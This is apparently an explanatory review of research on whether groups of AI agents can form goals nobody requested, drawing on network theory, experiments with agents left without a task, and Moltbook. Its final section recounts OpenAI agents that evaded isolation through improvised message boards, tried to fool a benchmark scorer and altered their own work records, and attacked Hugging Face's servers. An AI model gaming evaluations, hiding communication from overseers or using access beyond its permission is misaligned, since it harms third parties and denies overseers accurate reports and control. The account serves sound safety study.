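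The experiments on combining skills could not have revealed a new goal, because each test ended once the model had answered the problem researchers set. A model that solves more Countdown problems after practising with strings has become more capable, but nobody checked whether it would pursue anything if left alone. To find out, researchers would have to give a model with such skills some means of acting, leave it without a task, and see whether it kept pursuing the same outcome when they added obstacles.

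## Networks of specialised agents

In a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". He said little about how this would happen, and the phrase could describe two different events. A network might become able to do things that none of its parts can do, or it might start to pursue something nobody had asked it to.

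Most recent work is about the first event. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call such a group a patchwork AGI, and they define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They acknowledge Drexler's services as a forerunner, but the parts of a patchwork AGI are agents, which can decide for themselves to hand work to one another. The paper reports no experiments.

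### Four agents and a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report that four agents produce together. Suppose an investor wants a report on a supermarket chain. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work:

1. Agent B searches the web. It finds the chain's annual filings and a news story about a rival that closed half its shops last year.
2. Agent C specialises in reading documents. It extracts the chain's revenue for the last three years: £400 million, £420 million and £462 million.
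3. Agent D can write and run programs. It calculates that growth rose from 5% to 10%, and notes that the rise came in the year the rival closed its shops.
4. Agent A combines these results into a summary, which warns that the faster growth may not last.

The group can analyse a company's finances although no member can do so alone, mainly because each member lacks the necessary tools. A single capable model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could write the whole report, and many products now work like this. The example therefore shows that a group can pool its affordances. Showing that it can pool intelligence would require a task at which each agent fails even with all the tools.

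Tomašev and colleagues expect networks to grow anyway, because using the best model for everything is expensive. Suppose the best model costs $1 per request, while a specialised model costs 5 cents and can handle 90% of requests. If a company tries the specialised model first and sends only the failures to the best model, it pays an average of 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 cents per request. The saving is a good reason to build a network, but in this example the best model could have handled every request by itself. If that model is general, the network only does more cheaply what a general system could already do.

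A patchwork can be the first general intelligence only if individual models have gaps that other models can fill. Tomašev and colleagues write that models can solve PhD-level problems yet make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones, and that most cannot manage software tasks that would take a person three hours. METR's time horizons show that the best models have since passed this point. As single models improve, a network of weaker ones becomes less likely to be the first general intelligence.

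Networks could still matter once individual systems are general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes large groups of general systems as one of four routes to superintelligence, which it characterises as being more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes are making existing systems bigger, finding new methods, and having AI improve AI. The paper estimates that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years, so people could afford far larger groups of agents even if the agents stopped improving. This is an extrapolation from past trends, which may not continue.

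### What would connect the agents

A patchwork needs agents with complementary skills, which can come from different training, tools or scaffolds. For example, a scaffold for preparing tax returns makes a model follow the steps an accountant would follow, which may make it worse at planning a holiday. Two agents can therefore specialise in different things even if they run on the same model.

The agents also need a common way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues mention the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced to connect models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol. If engineers had to connect every pair of agents separately, 100 agents would need 4,950 connections. With a shared standard, each agent needs only one, for a total of 100. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

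Standards also lower transaction costs, which here are the costs of finding another agent, explaining the job and checking the result. Suppose an agent could translate a contract itself using $2 of computing, while a specialist would charge 50 cents. The agent will do the work itself if transaction costs are $3, but will hire the specialist if they fall to 10 cents. Many agents may face similar choices, so a fall in transaction costs could make many exchanges worthwhile at about the same time. Tomašev and colleagues worry that the network might then grow faster than people can develop safeguards for it. If transaction costs stay high, few agents will trade and a patchwork will take longer to form.

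Finally, a network needs a way to match tasks to agents. An orchestrator can do this, and a better orchestrator could make the network much more capable without changing the other agents. Alternatively, agents could find each other in directories and ask for help or pay for it. Agents with different owners have already interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A patchwork that formed through direct trade would be spontaneous combination, because nobody would have chosen which agents joined it, although engineers would have built the protocols and directories.

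People could also be part of the network. Agents might pay an electrician to inspect a building, or a chemist to answer one narrow question. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and the people do only their assigned tasks.

To reduce the dangers, the paper proposes that agents trade in markets separated from the open internet, and that people check actions such as payments before they take effect. These measures would make the network safer, but they would also raise transaction costs and so slow its growth. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them, the same reason that trading firms remove human reviewers.

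### How anyone would notice

A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network that grows by itself has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by its ability to solve tasks routinely that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They suggest monitoring:

- the most complex tasks that the best groups of agents can complete
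- how fast new collaborations between agents lead to new kinds of ability
- whether messages between agents settle into stable, busy sub-networks, which the paper calls "intelligence cores"

The change may be gradual, so they recommend following trends as well as setting thresholds.

To apply the main criterion, researchers would have to compare the group with each member working alone, given the same time and tools as the group.

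All of these signs concern capability. A busy sub-network, for example, might just be a payment service that everybody uses. The four agents who wrote the financial report could satisfy the main criterion for that task while pursuing only what the investor wanted. An observer could test whether a network has a goal of its own by withdrawing the request. The goal was the investor's if the agents stop when she cancels the report, but not hers alone if they go on collecting filings and look for somebody else to pay for them.

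### Where a group's goal would come from

In the financial report example, the investor supplies the goal and Agent A turns it into smaller tasks. A might also have acquired an unintended goal in training and be using B, C and D to pursue it. The group would then have a goal that no user wanted, but that goal would be A's. Combining the agents would only have given A more means to achieve it.

A group might also get a goal from the way its members reach decisions. Tomašev and colleagues cite *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that organised groups such as companies can be agents in their own right. On their account, a group is an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, preferences about how things should be, and the ability to act on both. This requires a way of combining the members' views that keeps the group's own views consistent,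 but not a group mind. Combining views in this way sometimes gives the group a view that most members reject.

To see how, suppose that a retailer lets three agents decide whether to buy a warehouse. The retailer's rule is to buy it if the price is fair and the site is suitable, and otherwise not to buy it. The agents disagree:

| | Is the price fair? | Is the site suitable? | Should the retailer buy it? |
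|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, like the members of Bales's company board. But if the group takes a majority vote on every question, it concludes that the price is fair, that the site is suitable and that the retailer should not buy the warehouse, which contradicts the rule. The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the price and the site and applying the rule to the results. It will then buy the warehouse, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

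The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group views if it accepts any consistent views from the members, gives all members equal weight and treats every question in the same way. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore give up completeness or one of these conditions. If it votes only on the premises, it no longer treats every question in the same way.

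How often this happens depends on how different the members are. If three agents judge the price and the site independently, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the group will buy a warehouse that most of its members reject in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. For very large groups, the figure approaches 25%. If the agents are identical copies that always agree, it never happens. So a group of different models is more likely than a group of copies to make a decision that most of its members reject.

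If the group now bargains with the seller, and finds another lender when the first bank refuses, it is goal-directed and is pursuing a purchase that most of its members opposed. Combining agents can therefore produce an aim that most of them lack. However, buying the warehouse is an instrumental goal. The retailer supplied the rule and its purpose, and somebody chose to have the agents vote on each premise separately. To arrive at a goal independent of their makers, the agents would probably have to set up their own way of making decisions and use it to choose what to pursue.

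The agents in many networks will make no joint decisions. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish groups that act like a company from systems that work like a financial market, where people follow their own interests and prices combine what they know. Like Drexler's economy of services, a market-like patchwork could be very capable while pursuing only the separate goals of its participants.

### Roles that form without an orchestrator

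Working groups usually divide their work, so it matters for the second claim whether agents can do this without being assigned jobs. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when they will, and supports it with numerical simulations, including one of 2,500 very simple agents. None of the agents are language models.

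The agents meet in pairs, and each one chooses to Go or to Defer. One can think of two programmers who both want to edit the same file. The payoffs are:

- both Go: each gets −1, because their edits conflict
- both Defer: each gets 3
- one Goes and the other Defers: the first gets 6 and the second gets 2

If agents have no roles, the stable outcome is for each to Go half the time. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the average payoff is (−1 + 3 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 2.5. The agents would do better if both always Deferred, but then either could gain by switching to Go. If one always Goes and the other always Defers, the average rises to 4, but the agents have to settle which of them does which.

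In the model, every agent carries a record of its past choices, which gradually fades. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of how their records differ. If an agent seems to have chosen Go more often than its partner, it chooses Go. Otherwise it chooses Defer. It then adds this choice to its record. An agent that happened to choose Go slightly more often at first is therefore more likely to choose it again, and its partners are more likely to defer to it.

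Let *x* be how far an agent's record differs from the average. While all the agents are still nearly alike, and leaving out random noise,

d*x*/d*t* = −γ(1 − Λ)*x*

where γ is the rate at which records fade and Λ, which Puelma Touzel calls the social loop gain, is the strength of the feedback relative to this fading. Suppose records fade by 10% a day. If Λ is 0.8, differences between agents shrink by 2% a day and no roles form. If Λ is 1.2, differences grow by 2% a day until the population splits into agents that usually Go and agents that usually Defer. The threshold is at Λ = 1.

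Λ is a product of several factors, including how long records last, how clearly agents can read them, how well they use what they read, and how the platform pairs them. The last factor is 1 if pairing is random and 2 if the platform pairs the agents that Go most with those that Go least. An operator could raise Λ from 0.6 to 1.2 by changing only how it pairs agents. Tests of individual agents would not detect this, because the agents themselves would not have changed.

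However, better matching can't make up for agents that are too limited. It can at most double Λ, so a Λ of 0.4 with random pairing rises to only 0.8 with the best pairing. Roles will then form only if something else improves, such as the agents' ability to use what they read.

Real agents would need more than one pair of roles. They might divide up planning, coding and reviewing, each with its own threshold. Role systems of different strengths appear one after another as Λ rises, but equally strong ones appear together, so a small change to the platform could suddenly organise the whole population.

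Puelma Touzel also finds a warning sign that roles are about to form. Below the threshold, random differences between agents have a variance proportional to 1 / (1 − Λ), which rises from 2 when Λ is 0.5 to 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Somebody who could see the agents' records could detect this rise, but only the platform's operator can grant that access, and it has little incentive to do so.

This account clearly explains how a division of labour could arise without an orchestrator, but not how a group could acquire a goal. Puelma Touzel gave the agents memories, visible records and a game that rewards complementary choices, and each agent still seeks only its own payoff. The roles persist, and they would probably return if somebody reset a few agents. But a traffic jam can also persist for hours as cars join and leave it, and it does nothing in order to survive. Puelma Touzel warns that language-model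 agents depart from rational choice in their own ways, so his theory may need changes before it fits them.

### Limits on working together

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses economic theory to explain why groups of agents might stay small. It distinguishes competence, which is how well agents do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work with others.

In their main example, a firm needs both coding and writing. If its workers have average skills *c* and *w*, its competence is

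*L* = 2 / (1/*c* + 1/*w*)

which gives most weight to the weaker skill. A coder with skills of 9 and 1 has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with skills of 1 and 9. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 and 5, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence, and it is close to the idea of a patchwork. But a team of identical coders averages 9 and 1 however many there are, so its competence stays at 1.8. A firm that runs thousands of copies of one model therefore gains nothing of this kind.

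Coordination determines how large a firm should be. As a firm grows, its workers can specialise more, but they also have more colleagues to keep up with. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *k*) − 1

where *k* is the workers' average ability to coordinate. With *k* at 0.75, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. If *k* is above 1, there is no best size, because adding workers always raises output per worker. Better coding or writing skills increase output but leave the best size unchanged. An AI could therefore be better than people at every task and still work best in small groups.

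Imas and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they describe the results as scenarios rather than forecasts. They think copies of one model might eventually pass the threshold, because the copies can share their complete working notes, whereas people have to summarise what they know. This creates a difficulty for the patchwork hypothesis, because different models have more to gain from working together than copies do, but may find it harder.

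Current systems seem to be well short of the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of language-model agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks, for instance because they lost information when passing work on or failed to check it properly. In other tests, adding agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Much of this research dates from 2025, so it may understate what newer models can do.

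They also report a problem with training, and credit researchers at OpenAI with the observation. Agents trained together tend to settle into working independently. To see how this could happen, suppose ten agents work separately on a problem, and each has a 20% chance of solving it. At least one succeeds about 89% of the time. If their first attempts to divide up the problem succeed only 60% of the time, training will favour working separately, even if practised teamwork would succeed 98% of the time.

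This may already be less of an obstacle. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that the company had trained earlier reasoning models to think alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. The article concludes that OpenAI has overcome the difficulty, and part of its evidence is how well the company's agents cooperated when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

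If so, the agents were willing to cooperate because OpenAI had trained them to. But agents that have learned to cooperate on mathematics problems may also cooperate on things that nobody intended. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a model that learned to combine string functions similarly became better at combining arithmetic skills.

It is less clear how much cooperation adds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Brown gave less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and most of it to the model they ran on. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the cost.

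Understanding AI also describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, where the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up when given more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that a group of *n* agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol works *n*^λ times as fast as one agent, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. By this estimate, 100 agents work between 10 and 25 times as fast as one, which is similar to estimates for teams of people.

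These results suggest that extra agents mostly save time. A study that Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley published in September 2026 found evidence against this. Teams of agents scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only a team finished. The financial report doesn't provide this kind of evidence. But the study's evidence comes from a few tasks, and it is too early to say whether the result will hold more widely.

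### Networks in use

The networks that companies had deployed by late 2026 were much simpler than the ones in these theories. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) reports that OpenAI would like its personal assistants, called dots, to communicate with each other, but that the company said on 1 December it was not actively working on this. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has an experimental feature, which users have to switch on, that runs teams of agents that send each other messages and share a list of tasks.

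In arrangements like these, a person may decide very little about how the agents work together. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (One Useful Thing), a management scholar writes that he had expected people would need to design groups of agents as carefully as they design companies. He now thinks he was wrong, because AI can learn to organise work as it learns other things. This is one observer's opinion. If a user asks for a result and a model decides how many agents to use and what each should do, the model is the designer of the group, but the goal still comes from the user.

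The clearest example of direct trade is Project Deal, an experiment that Anthropic made public in April 2026. Exame reports that 69 employees each received an agent to buy and sell used belongings for them, such as snowboards and ping-pong balls. The employees told their agents what they wanted and what prices they would accept, and Anthropic gave each employee a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, made offers and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees on each decision. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

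The outcome was spontaneous in the sense that nobody planned who would get which snowboard, but Anthropic built the market and the employees supplied the goals. If somebody had withdrawn a snowboard from sale, an agent trying to buy one for its owner might have looked for another. No agent had any reason to consider the total number of deals in the market.

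## Agents left without a task

In the networks described so far, a user or a developer supplied the goal. Some researchers have instead given agents a memory, a few tools and no task, to see what they would do. If such an agent settles on an aim and keeps pursuing it despite setbacks, no user requested that aim, though it may have come from the prompt or training.

### Eighteen runs without a task

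Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models. Each agent's only tools let it store notes in a permanent memory and send messages to a human operator, who usually just replied. In the prompt, Szeider told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Whenever the agent finished a response, software immediately started it again, with its last response as a private note to itself. Each model did three runs of ten such cycles.

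The 18 runs fell into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent began with ant colonies, which mark good routes with chemicals called pheromones. Programmers have copied this method to find short paths through networks. The agent proposed a "negative" pheromone to mark bad routes. It wrote out an algorithm, analysed a simplified version mathematically and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it reasoned through what the program would do and found four bugs.

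The agent's behavior looks goal-directed because it worked on an ant algorithm nobody had asked for, stayed with the project for most of the run, and found a substitute when it could not run its code. But the prompt had told it that it "must proactively choose what to explore", so it was following an instruction to pick a goal. We also don't know how firmly it held the goal, because nobody deleted its notes to see whether it would return to the project.

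The operator's replies could also affect which topics an agent chooses. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

Three of the six models showed the same pattern in every run. If all the models followed the overall frequencies in the table, three or more would be this consistent only about 3% of the time. Szeider set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which tends to make repeated runs alike. That can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 ran with the randomness set to zero and still showed all three patterns. The differences between models probably come mostly from their training.

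No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is some evidence against the idea that agents left alone will start to pursue instrumental goals such as survival. However, if 15% of such runs included either behavior, 18 runs would still contain no cases about 5% of the time. Ten cycles may also be too few for an agent to find a use for more resources.

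An informal experiment shows how stable these habits can be. Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, gave coding agents an empty computer and told them to decide what to do. Over several restarts, Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list app. Ou points out that giving agents a computer with a terminal already steers them toward writing code, and that his agents could not choose to do nothing.

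### Two copies in conversation

Anthropic tried something similar with two copies of Claude Opus 4 and described the results in the model's May 2025 system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The copies were given prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and left to talk to each other. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. The copies then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiment recalls that basically all the conversations went through the same stages.

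Anthropic calls this end point an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave it a task or role.

An attractor meets part of Soares's test for wanting something, because a system can reach it from many starting points. The test also requires getting past obstacles, and there is less evidence that the copies would do that to reach the spiritual stage. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before that stage. If they had been trying to reach it, they would presumably have kept talking.

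Repetition could produce the same drift even if the models had no aim. If each message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. A human user might change the subject, but a second copy of the model has the same habits and is likely to join in.

Anthropic later showed Claude the transcripts, and Claude described the conversations as joyful and worth continuing. This is weak evidence that Claude had been steering towards them, since a model can praise a result it did nothing to bring about.

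### Six agents that had to pay their way

Longer experiments give agents more time to develop aims. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks. The agents had no assigned task, but thinking used up each agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money would stop. They could post online, write programs and try to earn money.

At first, the agents mostly responded to messages and started little themselves. Their software, OpenClaw, came with a prompt that told each agent it was a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and must not pursue self-preservation or resources. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and instead described the agent as artificial life in the real world, which strongly hinted at which goals to have. The number of unprompted messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge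 that they can't separate spontaneous behaviour from the effect of the new description.

The agents were not very good at surviving. None earned enough to replace its starting money, so from 9 May the researchers paid each a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays for $5, the first money any of them had earned without being given a task. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that solves assigned problems competently is much worse at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. A system that strongly wanted to survive would probably have put more of its effort into finding such problems.

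The six agents did build things together. They wanted a way to tell an independent agent from a person posing as one, so sami proposed a system in which established agents vouch for each other by signing records of each other's memories, and the others adopted it. They also designed a procedure for moving an agent's memory to another computer if the group agreed that the agent's host had failed.

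These are among the best examples of shared projects that no user requested. They are weaker evidence that the agents combined spontaneously, because the researchers had connected the agents, made their survival depend on money, and often added features they asked for. The agents also knew something about the purpose of the experiment. Their joint projects served the survival goal that the researchers had built into their surroundings, so the group did not need to develop a new goal to start these projects.

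### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook brought far more agents together, with much less supervision. It opened in late January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents could post, and within days its users seemed to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and invented a secret language. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having over two million registered agents and no human users taking part in their interactions.

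People were more involved than this suggests. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered. A separate investigation found that people could post directly under any agent's name. Many of the agents also worked elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

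To estimate how much people had prompted, Li used the timing of posts. Agents on OpenClaw wake up at regular intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore calculated each agent's coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.3. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were influenced by people and 29.9% were in between. The other 82% of agents that posted did so too rarely to classify.

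These percentages are rough because the method may miss many agents that nobody was prompting. Suppose an unprompted agent wakes every four hours and has a fixed probability *p* of posting each time. Its CoV is √(1 − *p*), so an agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and falls in the middle group. A fault can raise the score further. For example, nineteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours give a CoV of about 1.45.

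Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests their owners were paying attention, but not that they told the agents what to write. Li also writes that regularly timed agents needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the paper's explanation of why they came back later.

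The evidence about particular cases is more convincing. Li traced six episodes that had attracted attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The earliest posts about consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" matched a phrase in Moltbook's instructions, which suggested topics for posts. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, as one would expect if people had been prompting them.

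An agent that nobody prompts still has a personality, which its owner describes in a file called SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that agents' behaviour depends mainly on this file and not on how other agents respond. Some agents can edit the file themselves, and their personalities have drifted as a result.

### Whether Moltbook's agents built anything together

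Agents on Moltbook proposed many joint projects, though posting a proposal is much easier than getting other agents to follow it. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists studies that found agents suggesting forms of government and economic systems, and founding religions.

The religion, Crustafarianism, began with a post announcing that 63 seats for prophets were still available. Its share of posts fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% afterwards. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma in which agents succeeded at only 6.7% of cooperative tasks, and calls this detectable coordination but not a robust ability to cooperate. It warns that the study has not been peer-reviewed.

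Most exchanges were brief. Li found that nearly 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second commented back only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. The true figure is probably higher, because Li had only about 12% of all comments and would have missed many replies. In a random sample of that size, a true rate of 9% would appear as 1%.

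In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) followed part of the site for 30 days and looked for coordination, which they defined as several agents commenting or voting on the same item at nearly the same time. More than 98% of these episodes lasted less than a day. This figure is weak evidence about shared projects, because the definition covers only bursts of activity soon after an item appears. Agents who worked together for weeks across many posts would show up as a series of short episodes.

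None of these measurements shows a lasting shared project on Moltbook. Two to four weeks of data could have missed a slow one, but the site gave tens of thousands of active agents a public place to meet. Connecting capable agents is evidently not enough to make them pursue a project together. They may have lacked a reason to cooperate, which a shared task would have given them.

### Instructions, loops and habits

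An invitation to do anything is still an instruction. Models are trained to follow prompts, so an agent told to explore will usually look for something to explore. Small changes in wording can also change the result. When Ou told Claude to spend about 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% on new ideas, Claude developed its simulation in much greater depth instead of adding one shallow feature after another.

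The software loop that keeps agents running also affects the results. Szeider's agents could not stop, because the software restarted them after every response. In conversations between copies of Claude, the most striking behaviour largely disappeared when the copies could leave, which shows how much being unable to stop can distort the results. On Moltbook, a timer activated the agents whether or not they had anything to post.

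But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had the same prompt and loop, so these cannot explain why GPT-5 made projects and Claude philosophised. Szeider suggests that training gave GPT-5 and o3 a strong bias towards completing tasks. Claude may have a similar but weaker bias. When Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks to choose from, the model ranked about 90% of those with positive or ambiguous effects above options such as doing nothing.

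Unlike the other two explanations, training doesn't make an unrequested goal any less real. If a model learned in training to seek more computing power, and did so whenever it had no task, its users would have good reason to worry. The goal would have come from training rather than from the model's abilities combining by themselves, but it could do just as much harm.

### How to test for a goal nobody gave

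A better experiment would vary these influences one at a time:

- **The prompt.** Some agents would receive an invitation to explore, others a description of their tools and nothing else, and others a statement that doing nothing is fine.
- **The loop.** Agents could stop for good at no cost, and would run again only if they asked to.
- **Training.** Researchers would compare a base model with versions of it trained to follow instructions and to complete long tasks. If an aim appeared only in the last version, that stage of training probably supplied it.
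- **Obstacles.** Once an agent seemed to have an aim, researchers would delete its work or block its usual method, and see whether it found another way to the same result.

To study groups, researchers would also compare each group with its members working alone and record every message from a person. A group would have a new goal only if it kept pursuing something that its members did not pursue alone and that nobody had suggested. Researchers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in one run in 100.

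No experiment can remove training altogether, because an untrained network produces only noise. At most, researchers could show that an aim appeared without a request, a loop or a reward that favoured it.

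## The Hugging Face incident: isolated agents that joined forces

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had a common reason to cooperate, which most agents on Moltbook lacked. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation on a security test, but they found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to cooperate or to attack anyone.

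Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. It then let two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study the agents' records at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account.

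### What each agent had to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each received a piece of software and a description of one security flaw, and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities.

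ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have no solution because nobody can use the flaw in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the other 700.

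About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the internal model to, among other things, be persistent and collaborate with other agents. Agents running on this model were therefore unlikely to give up on an impossible task, and had probably learned that other agents could be useful.

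### How they found each other

The agents installed software packages through a shared service that was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for ideas on this service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

Agents had invented such message boards before. Some had started one about five hours earlier in another part of the service, and the agent that started the main board did not know about it. OpenAI traces the first note to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and guessed that another agent might have it. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to a message board used by agents taking ExploitGym, but did not think they needed to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages.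 Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found another way to communicate.

The main board was part of a habit that OpenAI believes came from training agents to work together. The habit seems to have carried over to agents without permission to communicate, and these agents showed it more often as one of the internal model's training runs went on.

### A common aim based on a mistake

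Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how a flag was obtained. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

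The mistake gave agents with different tasks the same problem. An agent trying to break into an image viewer might have little use for another agent's work on a database, but both could use a general way to fool the scorer. This shared aim was an instrumental goal, since each agent believed it had to get past the scorer to pass its own test, so no agent had to persuade the others to adopt a new purpose.

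The agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones, alter the records of their own work and interfere with the scoring. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face, because some agents thought the company's systems might contain information about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way into the company's systems, and hundreds of agents then switched to the attack.

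By OpenAI's account, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They learned little that would help them fool the scorer, and the effort did not improve their scores.

### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

About ten hours after the founder's first post, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining computing budget found the board. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which became the main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that started with this coordinator. Other agents later took charge of the attack on Hugging Face and assigned different parts of it to specialists.

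In Puelma Touzel's model, roles develop from small chance differences between agents. On the message board, agents had an important difference from the start, which was their budgets. Agents with large budgets could coordinate work for days, while those that had nearly run out had less to lose from a dangerous experiment.

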